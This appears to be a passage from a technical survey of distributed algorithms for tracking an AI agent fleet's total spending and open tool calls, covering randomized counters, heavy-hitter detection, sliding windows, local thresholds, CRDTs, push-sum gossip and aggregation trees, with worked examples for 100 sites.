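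They also proved that O(√k/ε · log N) is the best possible when messages go both ways and k is below 1/ε² (400 for the example fleet). The proof uses a puzzle in which new spending has reached either 60 or 40 of 100 sites, chosen at random, and the coordinator must work out which. To answer reliably, the coordinator has to contact a fixed fraction of all the sites. It can face this puzzle repeatedly as the fleet's total spending grows.

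Unlike a sum of old readings, this estimate can exceed the true total and so trigger a false alarm. It also becomes unreliable if spending reacts to the published figure, which is likely in a fleet where people or agents slow down as the budget runs out. *$L_p$ Sampling in Distributed Data Streams with Applications to Adversarial Robustness* (2025) points out that the method relies on independent errors, and such reactions can make the errors dependent. Cohen and colleagues proved that the estimate can then develop a lasting bias, and saw one in simulations with 64 and 256 sites.

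An earlier remedy, in *Adversarially Robust Distributed Count Tracking via Partial Differential Privacy* (2023), hides the method's random choices by adding noise, which makes it more complicated and somewhat more expensive. Cohen and colleagues found a simpler one with the same O(√k/ε · log N) cost as the original:

1. At the start of each round, the coordinator collects the exact counts and adds them up to get n₀.
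2. It sets p to about √k/(εn₀) and sends it to all the sites.
3. After each call, the site sends a plain signal with probability p.
4. If the coordinator has received B signals so far in the round, its estimate is n₀ + B/p. The round ends when B reaches k.

Every signal adds the same amount to the estimate, whichever site sends it. Moving spending between sites therefore can't bias the estimate, even if someone chooses the site after seeing every message so far.

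Suppose a round starts when the example fleet has spent $5,000, or 250,000 calls. Then p is 1 in 1,250, each signal represents $25, and the round lasts until the fleet has spent about another $2,500. The whole day takes about 21 rounds and 8,500 messages, including the requests and replies at the start of each round. That is about a third fewer than the deterministic method's 12,500 messages, although the formulas suggest a tenfold saving for 100 sites. The estimate will also sometimes be off by more than 5% unless the coordinator raises p, which increases the number of messages. For this fleet, a report after every $5 is simpler, takes fewer messages and doesn't depend on chance.

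### Finding the largest spenders

When the alarm sounds, an operator usually wants to know which agent instance, customer, access key or task accounted for the spending.

Finding the largest spenders is easy if each one is active at only one site, as an instance is. Each of the 100 sites sends its ten largest spenders, and the ten largest in the fleet must be among those 1,000 entries. *A Communication-Efficient Distributed Data Structure for Top-k and k-Select Queries* (Biermeier, Feldkord and colleagues, 2017) reduces the number of replies further when one broadcast can reach every site. Each site draws a random level, and the coordinator queries the few sites at the highest levels first. Their answers let it narrow the range of values it asks about at the lower levels. Finding the ten sites with the highest spending would take about 18 replies on average instead of 100. But the coordinator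 has to send many queries one after another, so while the agents are still spending, it is better to query all 100 sites at once.

A spender that is active at many sites is easier to miss. Suppose someone uses a stolen access key to spend $6 at each of 100 sites, or $600 in total. If each site also has ten local customers who have spent $7 each, the key won't appear in any site's top ten, although it may be the largest spender in the fleet.

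A low cut-off solves this. Each site reports every spender above $1, and the coordinator adds up the amounts for each name. This misses at most $1 per site, so the total for any spender is at most $100 too low. The reports are still manageable, because a fleet that has spent $10,000 has fewer than 10,000 such entries. *Simple and Optimal Algorithms for Heavy Hitters and Frequency Moments* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of cut-off for a more general problem. With k sites, each site ignores any item below 1/k of the allowed error.

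If the operator needs the exact ten largest spenders, Cao and Wang's *Efficient Top-K Query Calculation in Distributed Networks* gives a method that always takes three round trips. First, each site sends its ten largest spenders, and the coordinator adds up the amounts it has for each name. Suppose the tenth-highest of these partial sums is $300. Any spender with a total of at least $300 must have spent at least $3 at one of the 100 sites, so the coordinator next asks each site for every spender at or above $3. It can then calculate the most that each could have spent and discard those that can't reach the top ten. In the last round trip, it gets exact amounts for the rest. In simulations, this method reduced network traffic by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with existing methods, depending on network size.

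Some operators may want a current list of the largest spenders all day, not just after the alarm. In *Optimal Tracking of Distributed Heavy Hitters and Quantiles*, Yi and Zhang (2008) define a *heavy hitter* as an item that makes up at least a fraction φ of the total. At φ = 5% and a total of $10,000, these are the spenders with $500 or more, of whom there can be at most 20. Yi and Zhang's deterministic method tracks them with O(k/ε · log N) communication, the same as the best deterministic method for the total alone. Huang, Yi and Zhang's random method again reduces this to O(√k/ε · log N). According to *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Woodruff and Zhang, 2011), even a single list made at the end requires communication on the order of the smaller of √k/ε and 1/ε². When k is below 1/ε², keeping the list current with the random method therefore takes only a logarithmic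 factor more communication.

The largest spender since midnight may not have caused the alarm. For example, a planned overnight job could have used $2,000 by morning and then stopped, while a faulty agent spent $800 in the last ten minutes. Each site can save its spenders' counts whenever the coordinator starts a new round, then subtract them from the current counts to find which spender has used the most since the round began.

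## Tracking totals that rise and fall, and totals over the last hour

An old report of spending is still a valid lower bound, but an old report of open tool calls may be too high or too low. An alarm based on old reports of open calls can therefore sound without cause or fail to sound when it should.

Small totals are the hardest to track to within a fixed percentage. *Continuous Distributed Counting for Non-monotonic Streams* (Liu, Radunović and Vojnović, 2012) gives the simplest example, in which a single site repeatedly opens a call and then closes it, so the total alternates between 0 and 1. No estimate is within 5% of both values, so the site has to report every change.

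A fixed allowance, such as five calls either way, removes this case but leaves a similar one. Suppose a site sends its count whenever it differs from the last report by more than five. If the count swings between 0 and 10, the site sends a message at every swing, although a single report of 5 would be accurate enough throughout. *Distributed Online Tracking* (Tang, Li and Tao) uses this kind of swing to introduce a better rule by Yi and Zhang. The site tracks which values would have been acceptable reports at every moment so far, and sends the middle one. At a count of 0, anything from −5 to 5 is acceptable, so it sends 0. At a count of 10, the acceptable range is 5 to 15, which leaves only 5. The site sends 5 and then stays silent while the swings continue. If no acceptable value remains, it starts again from the current count.

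With an allowance of Δ, this rule sends at most about log Δ times as many messages as would be needed if the whole day's counts were known in advance. But a fleet has to divide its allowance among its sites. If the allowed error is 5% of 2,000 calls, or 100 calls, each of the 100 sites gets an allowance of one call.

### One message for every two changes

Arackaparambil and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can avoid heavy communication in the worst case. Suppose 1,900 calls are open in the example fleet. With a tolerance of 5%, the alarm must be silent at this total and sound at 2,000. If each of the 100 sites could open one more call without sending a message, the total would reach 2,000 without the coordinator knowing. At least one site must therefore send a message when it opens its next call. An opponent who knows the method can open a call at that site and then close it,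 returning the total to 1,900. The opponent can repeat this process indefinitely, choosing a site that must send a message each time.

This forces one message for every two changes. If calls last two seconds, a fleet with about 1,900 open calls makes 1,900 changes a second, so the opponent can force 950 messages a second. Against an alarm on spending, a similar opponent could force only about 300 messages in total, because the amount spent never falls and is closer to the limit with each message.

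A wider tolerance reduces the number of messages by a constant factor. If the alarm may sound at any total above 1,000, each site could open ten calls before the total reached 2,000, and the opponent can force only one message for every 20 changes. Random choices might help more, since for methods that may be wrong a third of the time, the proven minimum is only one message per 300 changes at the original 5% tolerance. Even so, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of changes, unlike for a sum that never falls.

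### Measuring how hard a total is to track

The opponent needs a total that keeps moving back and forth by an amount that matters. Felber and Ostrovsky (2015), in *Variability in data streams*, measure how much a total does this. If f(t) is the total after the t-th change, its *variability* after n changes is

v(n) = Σ min{1, |f(t) − f(t−1)| / |f(t)|}, summed over t from 1 to n,

where a change that brings the total to zero counts as 1. An estimate with a 5% tolerance needs refreshing roughly every time the total moves by 5%. Opening one call uses up far more of that 5% when ten calls are open than when 1,500 are, and the formula weights it accordingly, at about 1/10 or 1/1,500.

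| How the total behaves | Variability after n changes |
|---|---|
| It only grows, by one each time | O(log n); about 14 for a million changes |
| It rises or falls by one at random, with a lasting upward drift μ | O((log n)/μ) on average |
| It rises or falls by one with equal probability | O(√n log n) on average |
| It alternates between 0 and 1 | n |

A total that mostly grows also has low variability. If the decreases so far never add up to more than β times the current total f, variability is O(β log(βf)).

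Felber and Ostrovsky's algorithm divides the day into blocks and makes the sites report less often when the total is large:

1. At the start of a block, the coordinator has the exact total. It chooses a whole number r so that the total lies between 2k·2^r and 4k·2^r, or sets r to zero if the total is below 4k, and sends r to all k sites.
2. Each site counts its changes, whether up or down, and sends a signal after every 2^(r−1) of them, or after every change if r is zero.
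3. After k signals, the coordinator collects the exact counts from all sites and starts a new block.
4. During the block, each site also reports its net change whenever this has moved by at least ε·2^r since its last report. If r is zero, it reports every change.

The estimate is the total at the start of the block plus the net changes reported since. When r is at least one, a block contains at most k·2^r changes, so a total that started at 2k·2^r or more can't fall below k·2^r before the block ends. Each site's unreported net change is less than ε·2^r, so the whole fleet's is less than ε·k·2^r. The error is therefore less than a fraction ε of the true total. When r is zero, the estimate is exact.

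Each block requires a limited number of messages and adds at least a fixed amount to the variability, so the total number of messages is at most proportional to v. Felber and Ostrovsky calculate at most 25kv + 3k messages for managing the blocks and 5kv/ε for the reports inside them. They assume that every block adds at least 1/5 to the variability, but the shortest blocks add only about 1/9, so these constants are somewhat too low. The growth rate of O(kv/ε) still holds, and it matches that of the deterministic method for counters, with v in place of log n.

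A randomized version needs O((k + √k/ε)v) messages. In each block, it runs two copies of Huang and colleagues' method, one for calls that start and one for calls that end, and subtracts the second estimate from the first. At any given moment, the result is within the tolerance with probability at least two thirds. This kind of guarantee can fail if the agents react to the published figure, as Cohen and colleagues showed for the original method.

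Some dependence on variability is unavoidable. Felber and Ostrovsky consider totals that jump between 10 and 13 at unpredictable times, with a tolerance of 10%. No single estimate is close enough to both values, so the coordinator must learn of every jump. Their lower bound applies to messages and stored data combined, which makes it weaker than a bound on messages alone.

### Changes in random order

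In Liu and colleagues' main model, an opponent chooses the n changes and may send each one to any site, but the changes occur in random order. Their algorithm needs O(√(kn)/ε · log n + log³ n) messages on average, far fewer than n for a long sequence. They also proved that every method needs at least a constant times √(kn)/ε messages, so the algorithm can't be improved much.

The saving comes from how slowly a random walk moves, since it takes about d² steps to move a distance of d. If 1,500 calls are open and the tolerance is 10%, the estimate stays good until the total moves by 150, which takes about 22,500 random changes. After each change, a site therefore triggers a full count with a probability proportional to 1/(εs)², where ε is the tolerance and s is the last exact total. With k = 100 sites, a full count takes about 300 messages, because each site receives a request, sends a reply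 and receives the new total. When εs is below √k, which here means fewer than 100 open calls, full counts would be too frequent, so each site reports its changes directly instead.

These figures leave out a safety factor. To make errors very unlikely over a million changes, the proof for a single site multiplies the probability by more than 4.5(ln n)², or about 860. At 1,500 open calls, a full count would then happen about once every 26 changes and use 300 messages, more than ten times as many as reporting each of those changes. With the same factor, the method would save messages only above roughly 5,000 open calls. A smaller factor may work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

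A lasting drift reduces the number of messages to about √k/(|μ|ε), leaving out logarithmic factors, because the total soon moves away from zero, where small changes matter most. The number of open calls can't drift upwards for long, since every call ends. Calls may not arrive in random order either. For example, thousands of instances may retry at about the same time when a shared tool fails. Liu and colleagues' accuracy guarantee depends on random order. Felber and Ostrovsky's deterministic algorithm stays accurate in any order, though it sends more messages when the order is unfavourable.

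### Steady use and bursts in the example fleet

Suppose about 1,500 calls are open at any time and each lasts two seconds, so 750 start and 750 end every second. Each start or end adds about 1/1,500 to the variability, so the variability grows by about one a second. At that rate, with 100 sites and a 10% tolerance, Felber and Ostrovsky's formulas allow 7,500 messages a second, five times the number of starts and ends.

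The algorithm performs badly here, sending between 3,500 and 4,500 messages a second in total, compared with 1,500 if each site reported every change. At 1,500 calls, r is 2, and a site has to report whenever its count has moved by 0.4 calls, which means after every change. Each block also takes 400 messages to manage and lasts only 200 to 300 changes. With 100 sites and a 10% tolerance, a site could leave a change unreported only if at least 3,200 calls were open, which is more than the shared tool can handle.

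The number of sites is the problem. If the organisation metered the same 5,000 instances at ten gateways, r would be 6 and a gateway would report only after a net change of seven calls. Each block would cover at least 320 changes and take 40 messages to manage. In total, the algorithm would send at most about 27 messages per 100 changes.

For the current fleet, a simple report from each site once a second takes only 100 messages a second. If calls start independently at a steady rate, the total typically changes by about 34 calls in a second, or a little over 2%. An error of that size is acceptable for a dashboard, but nothing limits the error during a burst.

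Suppose the total repeatedly climbs from 0 to 1,900 and falls back to 0. Each cycle has 3,800 changes and a variability of about 17, roughly seven times as much as the same number of changes at a steady 1,500. About two thirds of that variability comes from the few changes made while fewer than 100 calls are open. Requiring a percentage accuracy at all times therefore makes the sites send most of their information when the total is low. An operator protecting a tool that fails above 2,000 calls doesn't need a precise figure then.

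### Local thresholds and slack

An alarm needs much less, because each site can stay silent while it has no more than 20 open calls, its equal share of the limit. If all 100 sites are silent, the total can't be above 2,000. When a site opens a 21st call, it only has to send an alert, whereas it would have to block the call if the shares were permits.

Most alerts are false alarms for the fleet as a whole, because other sites usually have room to spare. Alfassi, Gabel and colleagues describe a standard way to handle them in *A Distance-Based Scheme for Reducing Bandwidth in Distributed Geometric Monitoring*. The coordinator asks a few other sites for their counts until it finds enough unused room, then moves some of it to the site that sent the alert. The changes to the shares, called *slack*, always sum to zero. If the coordinator can't find enough room, it collects the counts from all sites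 and sets new shares.

For example, site A opens its 21st call and alerts the coordinator, which requests site B's count of open calls and gets back nine. Together, the two sites have 30 open calls and a share of 40. The coordinator divides the spare ten equally, giving A a share of 26 and B a share of 14. This takes five messages: the alert, a request, a reply and two new shares. Requesting every site's count and sending every site a new share would take 299 messages.

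In the steady case, if each site averages 15 calls and the calls start independently, some site in the fleet goes from 20 calls to 21 about 31 times a second. Handling these alerts takes about 160 messages a second, at five messages each, as long as the shares stay near 20. A full collection after each alert would take more than 9,000 messages a second.

If the 1,900 calls in a burst are spread evenly, each site peaks at 19 and no site sends anything. But load is rarely so even. Suppose ten busy sites have 60 open calls each and the other 90 have five each. The total is 1,050, little more than half the limit. With fixed, equal shares, the ten busy sites would always be above their shares and would keep sending alerts, even though the fleet is in no danger of exceeding the limit.

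Basing each site's share on its load prevents this. The coordinator could give each site its current count plus nine calls, which uses nearly all of the 950 spare calls. The busy sites would still send frequent alerts, because a count that averages 60 typically varies by about eight, while one that averages five varies by about two. Shares of 86 for the busy sites and 12 for the others also fit within the limit, and they leave every site room for more than three times its typical variation.

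The coordinator can also hold back part of the limit. *Efficient Constraint Monitoring Using Adaptive Thresholds* (2008) calls such methods *non-zero slack schemes* and finds, through analysis and experiments, that they can greatly reduce communication. Suppose each site has a share of 15, which leaves 500 calls in reserve. The ten busy sites report their counts, which together exceed their shares by 450 calls. This is less than the reserve, so the coordinator can tell that the total is within the limit without asking any other site.

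Tests on network traffic support adapting the shares. *Network-Wide Heavy Hitter Detection with Commodity Switches* reports up to 70% less communication on recorded internet traffic than an existing method with a proven upper bound. That system detects unusually large flows of data, whose packet counts only grow within a measuring period, so the reduction may not be the same for open calls, whose number can also fall.

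*Functional Geometric Monitoring for Distributed Streams* (Samoladas and Garofalakis) gives a method that is less sensitive to uneven load, because it doesn't assign shares to individual sites. It adapts the round algorithm for spending to totals that can fall. If 1,000 calls are open and the limit is 2,000, the gap is 1,000. The coordinator sets the signal size to half the gap divided by the number of sites, which is five calls for 100 sites. A site sends a signal each time its count rises another five above its starting value and ignores falls. After 100 signals, the reported growth is at most 500 calls and the unreported growth is less than 500, so the total is still below 2,000. At the next signal, the coordinator collects all the counts and starts again with the new gap. One pass takes about 300 messages, whether the signals come from one site or from all of them.

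This method sends O(kV) messages, where V is the variability of the *gap* rather than of the total. It sends few messages when few calls are open and many near the limit. Local thresholds have the same weakness. At 1,900 open calls, the spare room is one call per site, as in Arackaparambil and colleagues' proof, so the sites may as well report every change.

As with spending, the alarm limit needs to be lower than the real one because messages take time to arrive. If 1,000 calls start every second and an alert takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, about 50 more calls will start in the meantime.

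### Conditions that are not plain sums

Some quantities can't be added up across sites. If one of two calls fails at site A and ten of 1,000 fail at site B, the local failure rates are 50% and 1%. Their average is 25.5%, but the true combined rate is about 1.1%.

*Geometric monitoring* extends local thresholds to such quantities. Each site treats its figures as a point, here with its failure count and call count as coordinates. The coordinator chooses a *safe zone*, a region where the condition holds. The zone is *convex*, meaning that the average of any points inside it is also inside it. So while every site's point is in the zone, the fleet's average is too, and no site has to send a message. When a point leaves the zone, the coordinator moves slack between sites as before.

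A fixed limit on the failure rate is simple to handle. The rate is at most 5% exactly when the number of failures minus 5% of the number of calls is at most zero. Each site can calculate this difference, and the differences add up across sites, so ordinary shares are enough.

A limit on how much call durations vary is harder to track. Suppose every call takes one second at site A and nine seconds at site B, and both sites make the same number of calls. Durations don't vary within either site, but the standard deviation across both is four seconds. The set of points that satisfy such a limit isn't convex, so the coordinator has to choose a smaller convex zone inside it.

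Samoladas and Garofalakis reduce these problems to a sum. Each site computes a single number from its figures, using a function chosen so that the condition holds whenever the sites' numbers add up to zero or less. For this number, Alfassi and colleagues use the distance from the site's point to the edge of the safe zone, counted as negative inside the zone. In tests with three functions and three real data sets, their method needed up to 2.5 times less bandwidth and up to five times fewer messages than Samoladas and Garofalakis's.

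The number of open calls is already a sum, so it needs none of this. Each site's safe zone contains every count up to the site's share.

### Spending in the last hour

A daily limit of $10,000 allows a faulty agent to spend thousands of dollars in a few minutes. Suppose the organisation also wants an alarm when the fleet spends more than $1,000 in any 60-minute period. Counting separately for each clock hour would miss some cases. If the fleet spends $900 between 12:40 and 13:00 and another $900 between 13:00 and 13:20, neither clock hour's total exceeds $1,000, although the fleet has spent $1,800 in 40 minutes.

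A *sliding window* always covers the last 60 minutes. Its total can fall even when no site does anything, because a dollar spent at 12:40 drops out at 13:40. An old report may therefore be too high. Unlike the end of a tool call, this fall is predictable, because a site has the expiry time of each amount as soon as an agent there spends it.

The simplest method uses *buckets*. Each site reports its spending for every minute, and the coordinator adds up the reports and keeps the last 60 totals. This takes 6,000 messages an hour. The total can be wrong by about a minute's spending at either end of the window, because the newest minute is incomplete and the oldest has partly expired. A minute's spending is about $7 at the permitted average rate, but $3,000 in a burst of $50 a second. Differences between clocks add further error at both ends.

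Filling the buckets by amount is therefore better. Each site sends a report after every dollar it spends, and the coordinator deletes the report an hour later. For each site, the estimate may include up to a dollar of expired spending and omit up to a dollar of unreported spending, so the estimate for 100 sites is within about $100 of the true total. At the permitted pace, the sites send about 417 messages an hour. Expiry requires no messages because the coordinator stores the time of each report.

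If the estimate has to be within a set percentage of the current total, the sites need a different rule. Chan, Lam and colleagues (2009), in *Continuous Monitoring of Distributed Data Streams over a Time-Based Sliding Window*, analysed the natural rule that a site reports whenever its count for the window has risen or fallen by a set percentage. They proved that this takes O(k/ε · log(εN/k)) bits per window, where N is the number of items that arrive or expire during it. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the coordinator also sends messages to the sites.

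Cormode and Yi, in *Tracking Distributed Aggregates over Time-based Sliding Windows*, reach the same bound with a simpler argument. They divide time into fixed one-hour blocks. At 13:20, the last hour has an older part, from 12:20 to 13:00, and a newer part, from 13:00 to 13:20. The count in the newer part can only grow, so each site reports when its count there has risen by, say, 5%. Each site has already recorded everything in the older part, so it can apply the same rule backwards in time, where that part's shrinking count becomes a growing one.

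To save memory, each site stores timestamps for a smaller share of older items. With a 5% tolerance, it stores the timestamps of the 20 most recent items, then of every second item until it has 20 more, then of every fourth, and so on. About 180 timestamps cover 10,000 items. When the hour ends, the site sends the coordinator the number of timestamps it has stored, then sends one bit as each timestamp expires.

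If the example fleet makes 500,000 equally priced calls a day, each site makes about 208 an hour. The method takes roughly 60 messages per site for the newer part and 70 for the older part, or 13,000 an hour for the fleet. Reporting every call would take about 20,800. The saving grows with the number of calls. With 100 times as many, the method would need about 35,000 messages an hour instead of two million. At the fleet's present size, the one-dollar reports suit it better.

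Chan and colleagues showed that if records can arrive up to L minutes late, their method for tracking a sliding window of W minutes needs W/(W − L) times as much communication. For a one-hour window, a maximum delay of 30 minutes doubles the communication, and one of 50 minutes multiplies it by six. A charge that the provider reports more than an hour late has already left the window when it arrives, so an alarm on the last hour's total has to rely on the counts kept at the gateway.

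## Keeping a total without a central coordinator

The methods so far all send the sites' counts to one coordinator. Like a central counter, it can fail and may be far from some sites. A network *partition* splits the sites into groups that can't reach each other, so sites outside the coordinator's group can't get the total, even though their agents may still be using resources. Preguiça (2018), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, names delay and partitions as the main problems with making distant copies of data agree before each operation. And if two companies share a tool, neither may want the other to run the coordinator.

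Instead, the sites can exchange counts with each other until each one can work out the total.

### Counters that sites can merge

A *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT) is a data structure that several machines can update separately and merge later. Machines that have received the same updates always end up with the same result. *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) describes several CRDT counters and explains why simpler designs fail. If each machine stores the total as a single number and two machines merge by keeping the larger one, they lose updates. When both have added 1 to a count of zero, they end up with 1 instead of 2. If they merge by adding their numbers together, a message that arrives twice inflates the total.

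Their *grow-only counter* avoids both errors by storing a list with one entry per site. A site increases only its own entry. When it receives another site's list, it keeps the larger value for each entry, and the total is the sum of the entries.

For example, site A spends $40 and sends its list to C, but the message is delayed. A then spends another $20 and sends its new list to B, which has spent $25. B merges the two lists and sends the result to C, which has spent $10.

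| What happens at C | C's entries for A, B, C | Total at C |
|---|---|---|
| C has received nothing | 0, 0, 10 | $10 |
| B's list arrives: 60, 25, 0 | 60, 25, 10 | $95 |
| A's older list arrives late: 40, 0, 0 | 60, 25, 10 | $95 |
| B's list arrives again: 60, 25, 0 | 60, 25, 10 | $95 |

Late and repeated messages don't affect the result, because the largest of several numbers doesn't depend on their order or on how often each appears. A lost message has no lasting effect, because any later list from the same site contains values at least as large. Like the sum of old reports, the merged total can be too low but never too high.

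In the example fleet, a list of 100 eight-byte numbers takes 800 bytes. If every site sends its list to one randomly chosen site each second, the fleet sends 100 messages a second. The number of sites that have a new value can at most double each second, so the value takes at least seven seconds to reach all 100 sites, and usually about eleven. During a burst of spending at $50 a second, a site's total may therefore be several hundred dollars too low.

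The design assumes that the sites are known in advance and that their counts survive a crash. If A restarts from zero after spending $60, the other sites keep the old value and miss A's next $60 of spending. A can prevent this by saving its count to disk or by starting a new entry after each restart. But each new entry makes the list longer, and the sites have to coordinate before they can safely delete old ones.

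### Merged counts of open calls

A grow-only counter can't track open calls, because a merge would undo every decrease. Shapiro and colleagues instead use two grow-only counters, one for increases and one for decreases. A site that has opened 30 calls and closed 20 has 10 open, and the fleet's total is the number of calls opened across all sites minus the number closed.

This total becomes correct once the changes stop and the last lists have arrived. In a running fleet, the changes don't stop, so the total may not match the true total at any moment. In the 12:00 handover of 20 calls from A to B, suppose C receives B's new list before A's. C then counts 30 open calls for each and gets the false total of 60 again.

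The sites can prevent this error by attaching their lists to every message they send each other, including the handover. B's list would then already include the 20 calls that A closed, so C couldn't receive B's increase without A's decrease. The merged lists would always describe a consistent global state. But this doesn't help if agents hand over work through a queue or shared file that doesn't carry the lists.

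### Push-sum gossip

In a *gossip protocol*, each machine repeatedly exchanges information with others, often chosen at random. Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke (2003), in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information*, introduced one called *push-sum*, in which a site stores only two numbers, however large the fleet is. These are a value s, which starts as the site's own count, and a weight w, which starts at 1. In each round, every site does the following:

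1. It keeps half of its value and half of its weight, and sends the other halves to a randomly chosen site.
2. It adds whatever it receives to the halves it kept.
3. It estimates the average count per site as s/w. Multiplying this by the number of sites gives the total.

Suppose sites A, B, C and D have 40, 8, 16 and 16 open calls, for a total of 80. In the first round, A sends to B, B to D, C to B and D to A. In the second, A sends to D, B to C, C to A and D to B. Each cell of the table gives the value and weight, then the estimated total.

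| Site | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 and 1: 160 | 28 and 1: 112 | 18 and 0.75: 96 |
| B | 8 and 1: 32 | 32 and 1.5: 85.3 | 22 and 1.25: 70.4 |
| C | 16 and 1: 64 | 8 and 0.5: 64 | 20 and 1: 80 |
| D | 16 and 1: 64 | 12 and 1: 48 | 20 and 1: 80 |

In the first round, B keeps a value of 4 and receives 20 from A and 8 from C, for a total of 32. This is high partly because A and C both happened to choose B. The weight corrects for that, because B also received a weight of 0.5 from each of them and now has 1.5.

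Kempe and colleagues proved that the estimates converge quickly if every site can reach every other and chooses among them with equal probability. With n sites, the relative error is at most ε, and stays there, with probability at least 1 − δ after

O(log n + log 1/ε + log 1/δ) rounds.

For 100 sites, a 5% error and a 1% chance of failure, the three base-2 logarithms add up to about 18. The proof doesn't specify a constant factor, so the actual number of rounds may differ, but doubling the fleet adds only a fixed number of rounds. The bound applies to counts that don't change. To track changing counts, each site adds the change in its own count to its value every round, and each change takes time to spread.

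A site can also estimate the total without knowing how many sites there are. *Dependability in Aggregation by Averaging* (Jesus, Baquero and Almeida, 2010) describes a version in which one site starts with a weight of 1 and all the others with 0, so the ratio s/w converges to the total. But most sites have no estimate in the first few rounds, and if the site with the weight crashes before sending any of it, no site ever gets an estimate.

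### Why a crash corrupts the sum

Push-sum works because the sites only transfer value and weight among themselves, so the values in every column of the table add up to 80 and the weights to 4. This property is called *conservation of mass*, and it no longer holds if a site crashes.

Suppose B crashes after the second round, when it has a value of 22 and a weight of 1.25. The other three sites have a combined value of 58 and a combined weight of 2.75, so their estimates of the average converge to about 21.1. Multiplying this by the three surviving sites gives a total of about 63, although A, C and D have 72 open calls. Multiplying it by the original four sites gives about 84, which is more than the original total.

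When sites can crash, *Near-Optimal Communication-Time Tradeoff* accepts any sum between the total for the sites that are still connected and the total for all the original sites. Here that range is 72 to 80, so both 63 and 84 fall outside it. For spending, only the upper end is right, because a crash doesn't refund the money a site has spent.

Later rounds don't correct the error, and further crashes add to it. According to *Dynamic Approaches to In-Network Aggregation* (2008), the error grows especially when crashes are related to the sites' values, for example if the busiest sites crash most often.

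A lost message also removes mass. The sender could take its share back if no confirmation arrives, but if only the confirmation was lost, both sites would then have the share. Jesus and colleagues point out that no protocol can fully resolve this uncertainty when messages may be lost and have no maximum delay. *Push sum with transmission failures* (2015) shows that without any correction the sites still converge to the same number, but that this number may depend on which messages were lost.

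### Repairing the sum with G-GAP

*Robust Monitoring of Network-wide Aggregates through Gossiping* (Wuhib, Dam and colleagues, 2008) extends push-sum to recover from crashes. In its protocol, G-GAP, each site exchanges messages with a fixed set of neighbours and regularly sends them *recovery shares*, which add up to the mass the site has kept minus its own original contribution. Each neighbour also records any mass it has sent to the site that the site hasn't yet acknowledged. If the site crashes, the neighbours add their recovery shares and the unacknowledged mass to their own values and weights.

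When B crashes in the example, it has a value of 22, of which 8 was its own, and a weight of 1.25, of which 1 was its own. Its neighbours therefore need to restore a value of 14 and a weight of 0.25. This brings the remaining mass to a value of 72 and a weight of 3, which gives the correct total of 72 for the three surviving sites.

The repair is guaranteed to work only if neighbouring sites don't crash within a short time of each other, because a second crash can destroy the records needed to repair the first. The guarantee also requires that messages between running sites arrive and that a site processes a neighbour's last messages before it learns that the neighbour has crashed.

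They tested G-GAP in simulations based on recorded internet traffic, mostly with 654 sites that each had about ten neighbours. The sites estimated the average number of web connections per site. When one site crashed every 1.25 seconds and recovered ten seconds later, G-GAP restored the lost mass each time. Without this repair, the error accumulated. In most measurements, the estimates were within about 5% of the true average. The error didn't grow noticeably as the network size increased from 82 to 5,232 sites. But when crashes were so frequent that about 20% of the sites were down, neighbours sometimes failed together and errors could accumulate again. The researchers concluded that the protocol would then have to restart.

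They also compared G-GAP with GAP, a protocol that adds up counts along a tree. With similar numbers of messages, G-GAP's average error was about eight times GAP's on the original traffic and 1.5 to 5 times GAP's on traffic with larger swings. GAP also handled frequent crashes better, which surprised the researchers. The comparison isn't quite even, because G-GAP gives an estimate at every site and GAP gives one only at the top of the tree. The simulations estimated averages, and the researchers expected G-GAP's errors to be larger for sums.

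### Adding up counts along a tree

In an *aggregation tree*, each site adds its own count to the subtotals from the sites directly below it and sends the result to the site above. The site at the top, the *root*, gets the total. The tree still depends on the root for the final sum, but the root doesn't have to receive a message from every other site.

The example fleet could have a root site with nine sites below it and ten more below each of those, for 100 in all. Every site except the root sends one message, so a full count takes 99 messages, of which the root receives only nine. The delay grows with the number of levels. Here the counts reach the root in two steps, which take a tenth of a second if each message takes 50 milliseconds.

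If the root requests each count, the request must first travel down the tree. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (Jesus, Baquero and Almeida, 2011) describes a way to get results more often. At regular intervals, every site sends a subtotal based on what the sites below it sent in the previous interval. The root gets a new total every interval, but it combines counts of different ages. With one-second intervals, the root's own count would be current, those of the nine sites directly below it one second old, and those of the other 90 two seconds old. For open calls, this can produce the same false totals as before.

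If one of the nine middle sites fails, the root loses the counts of 11 sites. At 15 open calls each, the total drops by 165, although the ten lower sites are still working and only need a new site to report to. If the root keeps using the failed site's last subtotal in the meantime, it may count those ten sites twice once they report by the new route.

A tree that sums counts has to ensure that each one arrives only once, because duplicates would inflate the total. Duplicates wouldn't matter if the fleet needed only the highest count at any site. The sites could avoid this requirement by sending grow-only lists up the tree. The root would merge the entries before adding them up, so it could receive the same count by two routes without harm. Astrolabe, a monitoring system that Wuhib and colleagues describe, instead uses gossip to copy subtotals between sites, so that a preselected site can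 immediately replace a failed one above it.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for 100 sites. The delays for mergeable counters and push-sum assume that each site sends one message per round.

| Method | Messages per round | Delay | Storage per site | After a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergeable counter | 100, each with 100 numbers (200 for open calls) | About 11 rounds to reach every site | 100 numbers (200 for open calls) | The site's last shared count stays in the total |
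| Push-sum | 100, each with two numbers | About 18 rounds for a 5% error, up to a constant factor | Two numbers | The error remains until the protocol restarts |
| G-GAP with ten neighbours | 1,000, each with six numbers | Same growth rate as push-sum if all sites are neighbours; no general bound for ten | A few numbers per neighbour | Neighbours repair the sum unless they crash too |
| Aggregation tree | 99, each with one number | One step per level | One subtotal for each site directly below | Lower sites are missing until they find another route |

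A mergeable counter keeps a crashed site's last count. This is useful for tracking spending, but when the counter tracks open calls, the other sites have to remove that count after some time, or the total will keep including calls that are no longer open.

The example fleet would gain little from push-sum, whose main advantage is that its messages and storage stay small. If every site sends an 800-byte list each second, the fleet sends only 80 kilobytes a second. With 10,000 sites, each list would be 80 kilobytes and the traffic 800 megabytes a second, so push-sum or a tree would make more sense.

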